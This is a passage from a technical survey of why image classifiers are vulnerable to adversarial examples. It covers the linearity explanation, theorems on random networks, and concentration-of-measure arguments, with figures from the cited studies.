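With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the shift equals $\varepsilon m n$. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each input does not depend on $n$, so for a given $m$ the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose all 150,528 weights have size 0.01 and the budget is 1/255. The worst-case shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. An attacker who chose the sign of each change at random would typically get a shift of only √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, because most of the terms cancel. The worst-case shift is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 388 here.

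A shift of 5.9 flips the answer only if it exceeds the score. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture and the pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, the score is typically about 388 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1.9, so the shift almost always flips the answer. Weights that line up with the picture can give a much larger score, because the pixels' own contributions then add up too. This is the starting point of the boundary-tilting objection, which attributes adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary rather than the number of inputs.

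Goodfellow and colleagues noted that engineers design deep networks to be close to linear, because nearly linear functions are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Designers also tune networks with S-shaped activations to operate mostly in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. If a network is this close to linear, an attack designed for a linear function should also work on it.

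### Error rates and transfer

The fast gradient sign method is that attack, and its success with a single step is the main evidence in the paper. If the loss curved sharply around each image, the gradient at the image would poorly predict the effect of a step as large as the budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, softmax regression (a linear classifier for several classes) misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, more than the deep network did. On CIFAR-10, with images preprocessed so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at a budget of 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers.

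Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a handwritten 4 progressively further along the gradient-sign direction. The scores for the ten classes changed in a nearly piecewise-linear way, and the model misclassified the image over a wide range of distances. This fits poorly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets.

For contrast, the paper also reports results for a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. Its error rate under the same attack was 55.4%, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The paper calls such networks naturally immune, in the sense that they have low confidence when an attack makes them give wrong answers. The network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, so this result is better evidence about overconfidence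 than about wrong answers.

The linear view also offers an explanation of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would get from the same data. Different training samples give that classifier similar weights, so a direction that misleads one network should mislead the others, and towards the same wrong class. They tested this by making adversarial digits for a deep network and showing the ones that fooled it to a softmax classifier and an RBF network:

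| Second model | Chose the deep network's wrong class | Same, counting only digits that both models got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of these digits that fooled the second model, about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network. The linear model was easier to fool and agreed with the first model on the wrong class more often, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network also agreed in over half of the shared mistakes, so some of the agreement must come from the digits themselves or from a linear component in the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a linear component, and accepted that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers.

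They also trained twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged their predictions. Averaging should have removed most of the weakness if it came from quirks of individual networks, but the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

### How the gradient grows with image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the argument from one linear layer to deep networks and corrected it along the way. For a small budget, the loss of any smooth network rises under the best L-infinity attack by about

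$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 ,$$

the budget times the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient. For a linear score this is the formula above, with the gradient in place of the weights.

The worst-case shift $\varepsilon m n$ grows in proportion to $n$ only if the typical weight size $m$ stays the same for larger images, and in practice $m$ shrinks. Engineers start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. A typical starting weight in the first layer then has size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the worst-case shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With a budget of 1/255, this is 0.22 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 1.52 for a 224 by 224 one. With weights of this size, the typical score is about the root-mean-square of the pixel values, which is below 1 in both cases. The larger image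 is therefore easier to attack, but the shift is 7 times larger rather than the 49 times that weights of constant size would imply.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same square-root growth holds for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, fully connected or convolutional, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. A network with more connections has more paths from each pixel to the output, but the standard scaling shrinks the weights along those paths just enough to compensate. The proof assumes independent random weights and does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

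Trained weights are not independent, so they tested the prediction by experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a similar network with the same number of parameters at each size. Copying pixels doesn't change the information in an image, and clean accuracy was the same at every size. But after ordinary training, the summed gradient still grew with $\sqrt{n}$, and vulnerability grew with it. The attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range.

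The experiment also gives a reason not to treat the growth as a law of high dimensions. A classifier for the enlarged images could average the copies of each pixel and then treat the image as small. Its score, accuracy and summed gradient would match those of the classifier for the original images. Ordinary training did not find that solution, but PGD adversarial training came close to it. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, with little loss of accuracy until the dependence was almost gone.

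### Theorems about untrained networks

Other researchers have studied how much of the linear explanation can be proved for networks with random weights. They measure changes in the L2 norm and start with a linear score $w\cdot x$ whose weight vector points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions. This vector is almost at right angles to any given input, so the score is about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, while the gradient has length $\|w\|$. Dividing the score by the gradient's length gives a distance to the decision boundary of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about 1/388 of the image's L2 norm, or 0.26%.

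These theorems use the changed-prediction definition because an untrained network has not learned to classify accurately. They prove that a small change to the input can change the sign of the network's output.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for most choices of weights, following the gradient in very small steps flips the output within a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient doesn't vanish because a random layer that narrows this sharply can still produce outputs in every direction when many of its units are switched off. The result holds for any distribution of inputs. They contrast it with the concentration theorems, which apply to any classifier but only for certain distributions. They argue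 that the cases worth explaining are those in which some robust classifier exists, since people recognise images without being fooled.

Real networks do not usually narrow this fast. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) dropped the narrowing requirement for networks with one hidden layer and showed that one gradient step is enough to flip the sign of the output. They scaled the inputs to length $\sqrt{d}$. The output and the gradient then both have size about 1, and the gradient stays nearly constant over any distance much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, so a step of length about 1 flips the sign. They describe this as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis. In their simulations, a single step flipped every sampled input once the input dimension and the width both exceeded 50. For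 ReLU networks, they noted that a step in a direction that depends only on the weights would also work, giving a universal perturbation in this simple model.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is exponentially wider than another. It also showed that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because nearly every input gets the same answer.

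The cap on width left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu (2022) showed in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that they are not. Their proof holds for any width and most activation functions. It requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not everywhere around the input.

These results all concern fully connected networks, but image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples. The proof doesn't show how to find them, and the distance within which it guarantees one is in general longer than for fully connected networks.

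### Three lemmas for convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) closed both gaps in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. For an input with no entry larger than 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are not close to zero, the input's length is about the square root of its dimension, so the step's length relative to the input is about one over that square root. This rate cannot improve in general, because a much shorter change would almost certainly fail to flip the sign of a random linear score.

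Write $f$ for the network's output and suppose $f(x)$ is positive. The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability over the random weights:

1. The output is bounded, so $|f(x)| \le a$ for some constant $a$.
2. The gradient is large, so $\|\nabla f(x)\| \ge C$ for some constant $C > 0$.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby. At every point within a distance of $2a/C$, it differs from $\nabla f(x)$ by at most $C/3$.

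By the second and third lemmas, the gradient has a length of at least $2C/3$ everywhere in that neighbourhood. Moving downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore lowers the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}.$$

The output started at no more than $a$, so it ends at $-a/3$ or below, and its sign has changed. One straight step works as well as a gradual descent because the gradient barely changes direction along the way.

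The first lemma follows from the scaling of the weights, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. To prove the second, Daniely and Mehalel show that each layer shrinks a given direction by at most a constant factor, so a constant number of layers cannot shrink it to nothing.

The third lemma is the hard one, and it concerns near-linearity. Changing the input changes the slopes of the activation functions, which changes the gradient. The total change in these slopes is bounded, and in a large network each unit contributes only a tiny part of the gradient, so the overall effect goes to zero as the image grows. To make this precise, Daniely and Mehalel have to limit how much a convolutional layer can stretch any input. A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, so it contains few independent random numbers for its size, and the usual bounds for random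 matrices are too weak. They therefore split the input into spatial frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, which leaves many small random matrices for which the usual bounds are strong enough.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers is constant and that the number of channels (values per position) at most doubles from one layer to the next. The activation must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for the ReLU.

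These conditions differ from practice. The CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, for example, go from 3 colour channels to 64 in the first layer. One step of the proof bounds a failure probability, and for a 224 by 224 image that bound is below 1 only if every layer, including the input, has more than 2,000 channels. The constants are also loose. Even with one convolutional layer, they allow a step longer than 10,000, while a colour image of that size with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 388. The theorem establishes how the distance scales with dimension, but evidence that the distance is short at ordinary sizes has to come from simulations, such as those of Bubeck and colleagues on fully connected networks.

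### From random weights to trained ones

The theorems apply to networks with random weights, which nobody deploys. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) object in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that the theorems do not explain why networks remain fragile after training has made them accurate. Training could flatten the function around the images, and its behaviour before training would then be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Bartlett and colleagues had also left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

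Wang and colleagues answered part of the objection by studying lazy training, in which a very wide network fits the data while each unit's weights move only a tiny distance from their random starting values. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that every network within this distance of its starting point has a robust error of at least 0.9 against changes of relative length about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The result holds whichever of these networks training produces, and it also applies to adversarial training if the weights move as little.

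The proof requires a width between roughly $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. With the unspecified constants set to 1, no width meets both limits until the input has about three million dimensions, so this theorem is also about very large inputs. Wang and colleagues also found in experiments that robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from their starting values. This is good evidence about lazy training, but it also suggests the conclusion may weaken for networks whose weights move a long way.

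The other replies are empirical. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, after scaling each MNIST image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 test digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original, the order of magnitude that the random-weight theory predicts. Work by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues may explain the match. They found that gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images, where the gradients kept their square-root dependence on image size. They suggested that away from the training points a network may behave somewhat as it did before training. If so, theorems about random weights are relevant to trained networks on images outside the training set, which are the ones that matter. The evidence, though, comes from one kind of network and small images.

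### Linearity or steepness

Another objection is that adversarially trained networks are often more locally linear than ordinary ones, meaning that their gradient changes less within the norm ball around an image, yet they are more robust. If being too linear made networks fragile, making them more linear should make them less robust. Bubeck and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Qin and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, whose title describes linearity as a route to robustness.

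The objection succeeds against the simplest version of the view. Both rules in the two-coordinate toy problem are exactly linear, and only the steeper one is fragile. A linear score withstands every change within the budget when

$$|w\cdot x + b| > \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 ,$$

and nothing in this condition penalises linearity as such. What matters is how steep the function is compared with the size of its output.

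The best reply is to restate the view: small changes add up to a large one when the summed gradient is large relative to the score. Near-linearity instead explains why an attacker can find the damaging change with one gradient step and why a larger step in the same direction keeps working. An adversarially trained network can be almost linear near an image and still be robust there because its slope is small.

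The measurements of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support this version. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences, including PGD adversarial training and a direct penalty on the size of the input gradient. Vulnerability was almost entirely a function of the average gradient size, whichever defence had produced it. They also showed why the defences behave alike. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images minimises, to a first approximation,

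$$L + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 ,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steepness. In the experiments, penalising the gradient and training on attacked images gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

Those attacks used a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over 1/255. At 8/255, a first-order approximation of the loss explains less of the attacks' effect. Twenty attack steps lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network clearly more than one step did. If the loss were exactly linear, the extra steps would have made no difference.

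Goodfellow and colleagues also had a second sense of "linear" in mind, to which the objection does not apply. A shallow linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be flat around each training image and still give different outputs for different images, but a deep network can do this by changing steeply in the space between them. Such a function is close to linear in each small neighbourhood and far from linear over longer distances. They noted that standard training does not require a function of this shape, and they suspected that the features that make networks easy to train also make such a function hard to learn.

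Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but made the gradients much larger and the network much less robust. Adding up tiny changes across many pixels explains why large gradients make a network vulnerable, but not why gaining the last few points of accuracy should require larger gradients.

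## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Better training might remove steep gradients, but a more pessimistic view attributes adversarial examples to the number of dimensions itself. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every point can lie close to any region of moderate size, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors fill such a region, almost every image is close to an error, whatever the training method. Mathematicians have proved this property for many idealised distributions, and the main disagreement is whether photographs resemble any of them.

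### Concentration of measure on a sphere

If the northern half of a globe of radius 1 is painted red, about 55% of the surface is either red or within 0.1 of the red half. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, the share is almost 99%. The squared coordinates of any point on the sphere add up to 1, so with $n$ coordinates a typical one has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 for 500. A random point's height above or below the equator is one such coordinate, so nearly the whole surface is close to the equator when $n$ is large. In 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image, more than 99.99% of the sphere is either red or within 0.01 of the red half.

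Any red region that covers half the sphere, however scattered, comes within 0.1 of at least as many points as a half sphere does. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem of geometry, which implies that no set covering half the sphere has a smaller neighbourhood than a half sphere. This makes it possible to prove results about all classifiers at once, because the proofs depend only on the size of the region where a classifier errs, not on its shape.

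### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on artificial data with an exactly known distribution. Each input was a random point in 500 dimensions, at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the origin, and the classifier had to tell which. A rule that checks whether the distance exceeds 1.15 is robust and perfectly accurate.

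They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned to the sphere after each step, so every altered input was still a valid example with the same true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

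Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. The best case is a classifier whose errors all lie in a single cap around one pole. For an error rate of 1% this number is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000. Three quite different networks, one of them with 29 million parameters, came close to this limit throughout training. On this dataset, then, the only way to make a good network much more robust is to reduce its error rate drastically.

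The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, but ordinary training can fail to find such a classifier or even move away from one. One of the networks had an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, described by 500 coefficients, and made no errors exactly when all of them lay between 0.59 and 1. Training with unlimited fresh data found a perfect solution, but training on a million points left 325 of the coefficients outside that range. The estimated error rate was still only about $10^{-20}$, because the effects of the coefficients that were too large and too small cancelled out on a random point. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, the average loss kept falling but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors.

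The limit seems much looser for real images. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The network's test error alone therefore cannot explain why its adversarial examples are so close.

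### From spheres to other distributions

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument to every distribution with the same property. They measured this property with the concentration function $\alpha(b)$, the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from a set containing at least half of them. A distribution is concentrated if $\alpha(b)$ is tiny even for a small $b$.

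The proof has two steps. The first shows that if a classifier errs on a share of inputs larger than $\alpha(b)$, then more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error. Suppose instead that at least half lie further than $b$ from every error. By the definition of $\alpha$, all but a share of at most $\alpha(b)$ of inputs lie within $b$ of this distant half. Since the errors make up a larger share than $\alpha(b)$, at least one of them must lie within $b$ of the distant half, which is a contradiction. The second step applies the definition again, this time to the set of inputs within $b$ of an error. If the attacker can move inputs a further $b_2$, they can reach an error from all but a share of at most $\alpha(b_2)$ of inputs.

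The theorem uses the error-region definition and covers uniform distributions on the sphere and the cube, normal distributions, and any list of independent values. If the 150,528 values of a colour image were independent and a classifier erred on 1% of images, changing about 1,180 of them would be enough to cause an error on at least 99% of images. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find such changes in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the search would not protect the classifier.

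Pixel values are far from independent, since neighbouring ones are usually similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated.

### Images from a smooth generator

One way to get closer to real images is to assume that a generative model produces them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that each image is $g(z)$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ independent normal variables and $g$ is a smooth function, such as a neural network trained to generate pictures. Suppose that $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$ and that the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the images. The share of images on which a change of length $\eta$ can alter the answer is then at least

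$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. If the images are scaled to be about as long as the lists $z$, a typical image has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a change of $2L$ is small compared with the image when $d$ is large and $L$ is not.

This result uses the changed-prediction definition, so it applies even to a perfect classifier, and also to people. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision withstands small changes, no smooth generator with very many dimensions can describe natural images.

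Their transfer theorem offers a geometric alternative to the linear explanation. If two classifiers disagree on a share $\delta$ of images, a single perturbation of length $\eta$ can change both classifiers' answers on at least the share given above minus $2\delta$ (under a slightly stricter condition on class sizes). With 5% disagreement and $\eta = 2L$, this lower bound is 73% of images. The theorem guarantees that shared perturbations exist, but not that an attack on one network will find them or that both networks will choose the same wrong class.

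Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with actual classifiers, using a generator with 100 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the theory guarantees that changes of at most 10% of an image's length are enough to change the classification of a quarter of the images. A standard network needed only 0.02% for a quarter of the images, and an adversarially trained one needed 0.2%. The bound is therefore compatible with classifiers 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network. Part of the gap may come from their estimate of the generator's smoothness, which they regard as conservative. Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem does not explain why successful changes are so small.

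### The unit cube and its density limit

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied images whose $n$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so each image is a point in the $n$-dimensional unit cube. They assumed that a class's probability density never exceeds some number $U$. A uniform distribution over the whole cube has density 1 everywhere, and a class confined to a small part of the cube must have a higher density there.

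Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The other half or more is the region where the classifier gives a different answer. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the points further than $\varepsilon$ from that region have a total volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ in the L2 norm. Only images at these points are safe, and the class can put at most $U$ times that volume of probability there. The share of the class that the classifier either gets wrong already or gets wrong after a change of length $\varepsilon$ is therefore at least

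$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the fraction is 0.0069, so for $U = 1$ the share is at least 99.3%. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. In a 224 by 224 colour image, spreading a change of length 1 evenly over all values changes each by about two-thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale.

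A simple classifier shows why such a small change is enough. Suppose an image's $n$ pixel values are independent and uniform on $[0, 1]$, and the classifier separates bright images from dark ones by the sum of the values. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/12}$, while a change of length 1 can shift it by $\sqrt{n}$, or about 3.5 standard deviations. Hardly any image is that far from the dividing line. The tiny changes to individual pixels add up as in the linear explanation, but the theorem extends the conclusion to decision boundaries of every shape.

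The assumption about density is very strong. A class with $U = 1$ is uniform over the whole cube, so two such classes would be identical and no classifier could separate them. Two classes that each fill half of the cube have $U = 2$, which lowers the guaranteed share only to 98.6%. But once $U$ passes about 145, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. If just eight pixel values always stayed in the upper half of their range, $U$ would be at least $2^8 = 256$. Even with a larger budget of length 12.2, equivalent to changing every value by 8/255, restricting about 680 of the 150,528 values in the same way is enough to remove the guarantee.

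The bound is also weak for the L-infinity norm, where it guarantees nothing at a budget of 8/255, even for $U = 1$. This is not just a defect of the proof, because if a classifier uses only one pixel value, the attacker can change that value by no more than 8/255.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves argued that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They considered MNIST digits enlarged by turning each pixel into a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length $\varepsilon$, every classifier of the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable to changes of length $b\varepsilon$, and vice versa. The images also become $b$ times as long, so enlarging them does not change the best possible robustness relative to image length. In their experiments, as in those of Simon-Gabriel and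 colleagues, only adversarially trained networks came close to this scaling, with the length of the change needed to fool them roughly doubling when the image width doubled.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). Classifiers of CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggested that photographs vary in more ways than digits do, which spreads each class over more of the cube and lowers $U$. They could not measure $U$ for real photographs, and concluded that the general question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and how large a change the attacker can make.

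### Errors in random noise

Because the distribution of natural images is unknown, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied images with added random noise, whose distribution they could choose. They took one clean image at a time and studied noisy copies of it, made by adding an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value.

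If the decision boundary near the image is flat, only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this component also has standard deviation $\sigma$. When the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies (less than half), the distance from the clean image to the boundary is exactly

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer because it spreads over all dimensions. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for an image with 150,528 values. A network can therefore withstand 99% of random changes of length 39 and still fail under a well-chosen change about 1/170 as long. Moving the boundary out to 0.5 would require cutting the error rate in the same noise from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10 million.

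Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks followed the flat-boundary relationship. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the relationship. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the rate of noise errors towards one class does not always indicate how close the nearest error of any class is.

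The isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the inequality allows. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so their error rates on noisy images account for most of their fragility on those images. The inequality does not cover the clean image at the centre. The evidence there is the measured match with a flat boundary.

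This link can also be used to test defences. Adversarial training reduced errors in noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved adversarial robustness. Several published defences that only disrupted the attacker's gradients did not reduce errors in noise. But the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstood small perturbations without making fewer errors in noise, because its boundary was far from flat. The link also does not extend to all kinds of image damage. Under the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary network.

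Daniely avoided assumptions about images in another way, by applying concentration of measure to the weights of a random network. Rotating the random weights of a layer has the same effect as rotating its input, and in high dimensions almost every rotation is close to one that flips the answer. This makes the proof that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional networks fairly short.

### Classes that fill almost no volume

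In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) give a condition that a distribution must meet for a robust classifier to exist. Almost all the probability of a class must lie in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such a class "concentrated", but this property is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the word "localised" instead.

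They first proved that robustness requires localisation. If a classifier withstands changes of length $\varepsilon$, the images of a class must lie at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region with that label. In high dimensions, removing a thin outer layer from a region leaves almost none of its volume. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 4 parts in $10^{14}$ of its volume when its radius shrinks to 0.99. The robustly classified images of at least one class must therefore fit into a tiny volume, and the same is true of every class if all are equally common.

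Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the regions are also far enough apart. If hardly any image of one class comes within $2\varepsilon$ of another class's region, the classifier can assign each class's label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of its region.

They illustrated this with two classes on a sphere. The first lies within 0.1 of a pole, and every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely, so its density rises steeply towards the pole. The second is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and in high dimensions nearly all of it is near the equator. A flat cut at the edge of the first class separates the two. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut, and almost none of the second. The density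 of the first class has no upper limit, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here.

Pal and colleagues' result is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the data are spread out. They prove that a robust classifier exists in the favourable case, but give no general method for finding one. They also argue that natural images must be localised, because people classify them fairly robustly. That inference depends on how robust human vision is, and the distance between real image classes has to be measured separately.

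### The same pictures at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumptions and predictions of these theorems on three image sets: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They shrank the high-resolution originals to several sizes, so the number of dimensions changed while the subject matter stayed the same.

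To estimate how localised a class is, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the main directions of variation, and calculated

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}.$$

A $\lambda$ of 0.8 means the sides of the box have a geometric mean length of $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45. As the image width rose from 32 to 96 pixels, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. The classes' volume therefore shrank at least exponentially with the number of dimensions. Classes also became smaller relative to a box around the whole image set.

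The estimate relies on too few original images. A box in $n$ dimensions has no volume unless it contains more than $n$ images, so the researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise processing a few hundred or more originals. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, barely fewer than the number of copies. New photographs would probably fall outside such a box, and some of the rise in $\lambda$ may come from the shortage of images. Still, the estimate would have to be very different for the theorem for the cube to explain the attacks in the study. Even with $\lambda = 0.8$, the theorem's bound becomes informative only when the attacker can change pixel values by about half of their full range, while those attacks needed changes of at most a few steps out of 255.

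Because the theorems left the outcome open, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 classifiers on images 64 to 400 pixels wide. They combined four network designs with four training regimes: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two kinds of preprocessing meant to remove perturbations. For each classifier, they used PGD to search for the smallest L2 change to an image that would fool it. They then recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this result for the most robust classifier at each image size, converted to a typical change per pixel value and the total length of the change.

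| Image set | Change per value, 64 pixels wide | Change per value, 400 pixels wide | L2 length, 64 pixels wide | L2 length, 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 steps of 255 | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks became easier at higher resolution because each pixel value had to change less. The necessary mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30 and more than 20 for ResynthDB. The total length of the change still increased by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, but an image 400 pixels wide, treated as a vector of pixel values, is about 6.25 times as long as one 64 pixels wide. If the extra pixels had only been copies, the best possible robustness would have grown by the same factor. Real photographs also gain detail, which may bring the classes closer together relative to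 the length of the images. Or the networks may make poor use of the added dimensions, as ordinarily trained networks do even when the extra pixels are copies.

The other part of the study concerned targeted attacks. Concentration theorems are strongest for regions that fill at least half of the space, but a single target class usually fills much less. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that if the target region fills at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, an extra length slightly above

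$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\ln\frac{1}{V_0}}$$

is enough. For a region that fills one thousandth of the cube this is about 1.5, whatever the number of pixels, so the relative extra cost vanishes as images grow. The proof makes the same assumption about density that the team's own measurements call into question.

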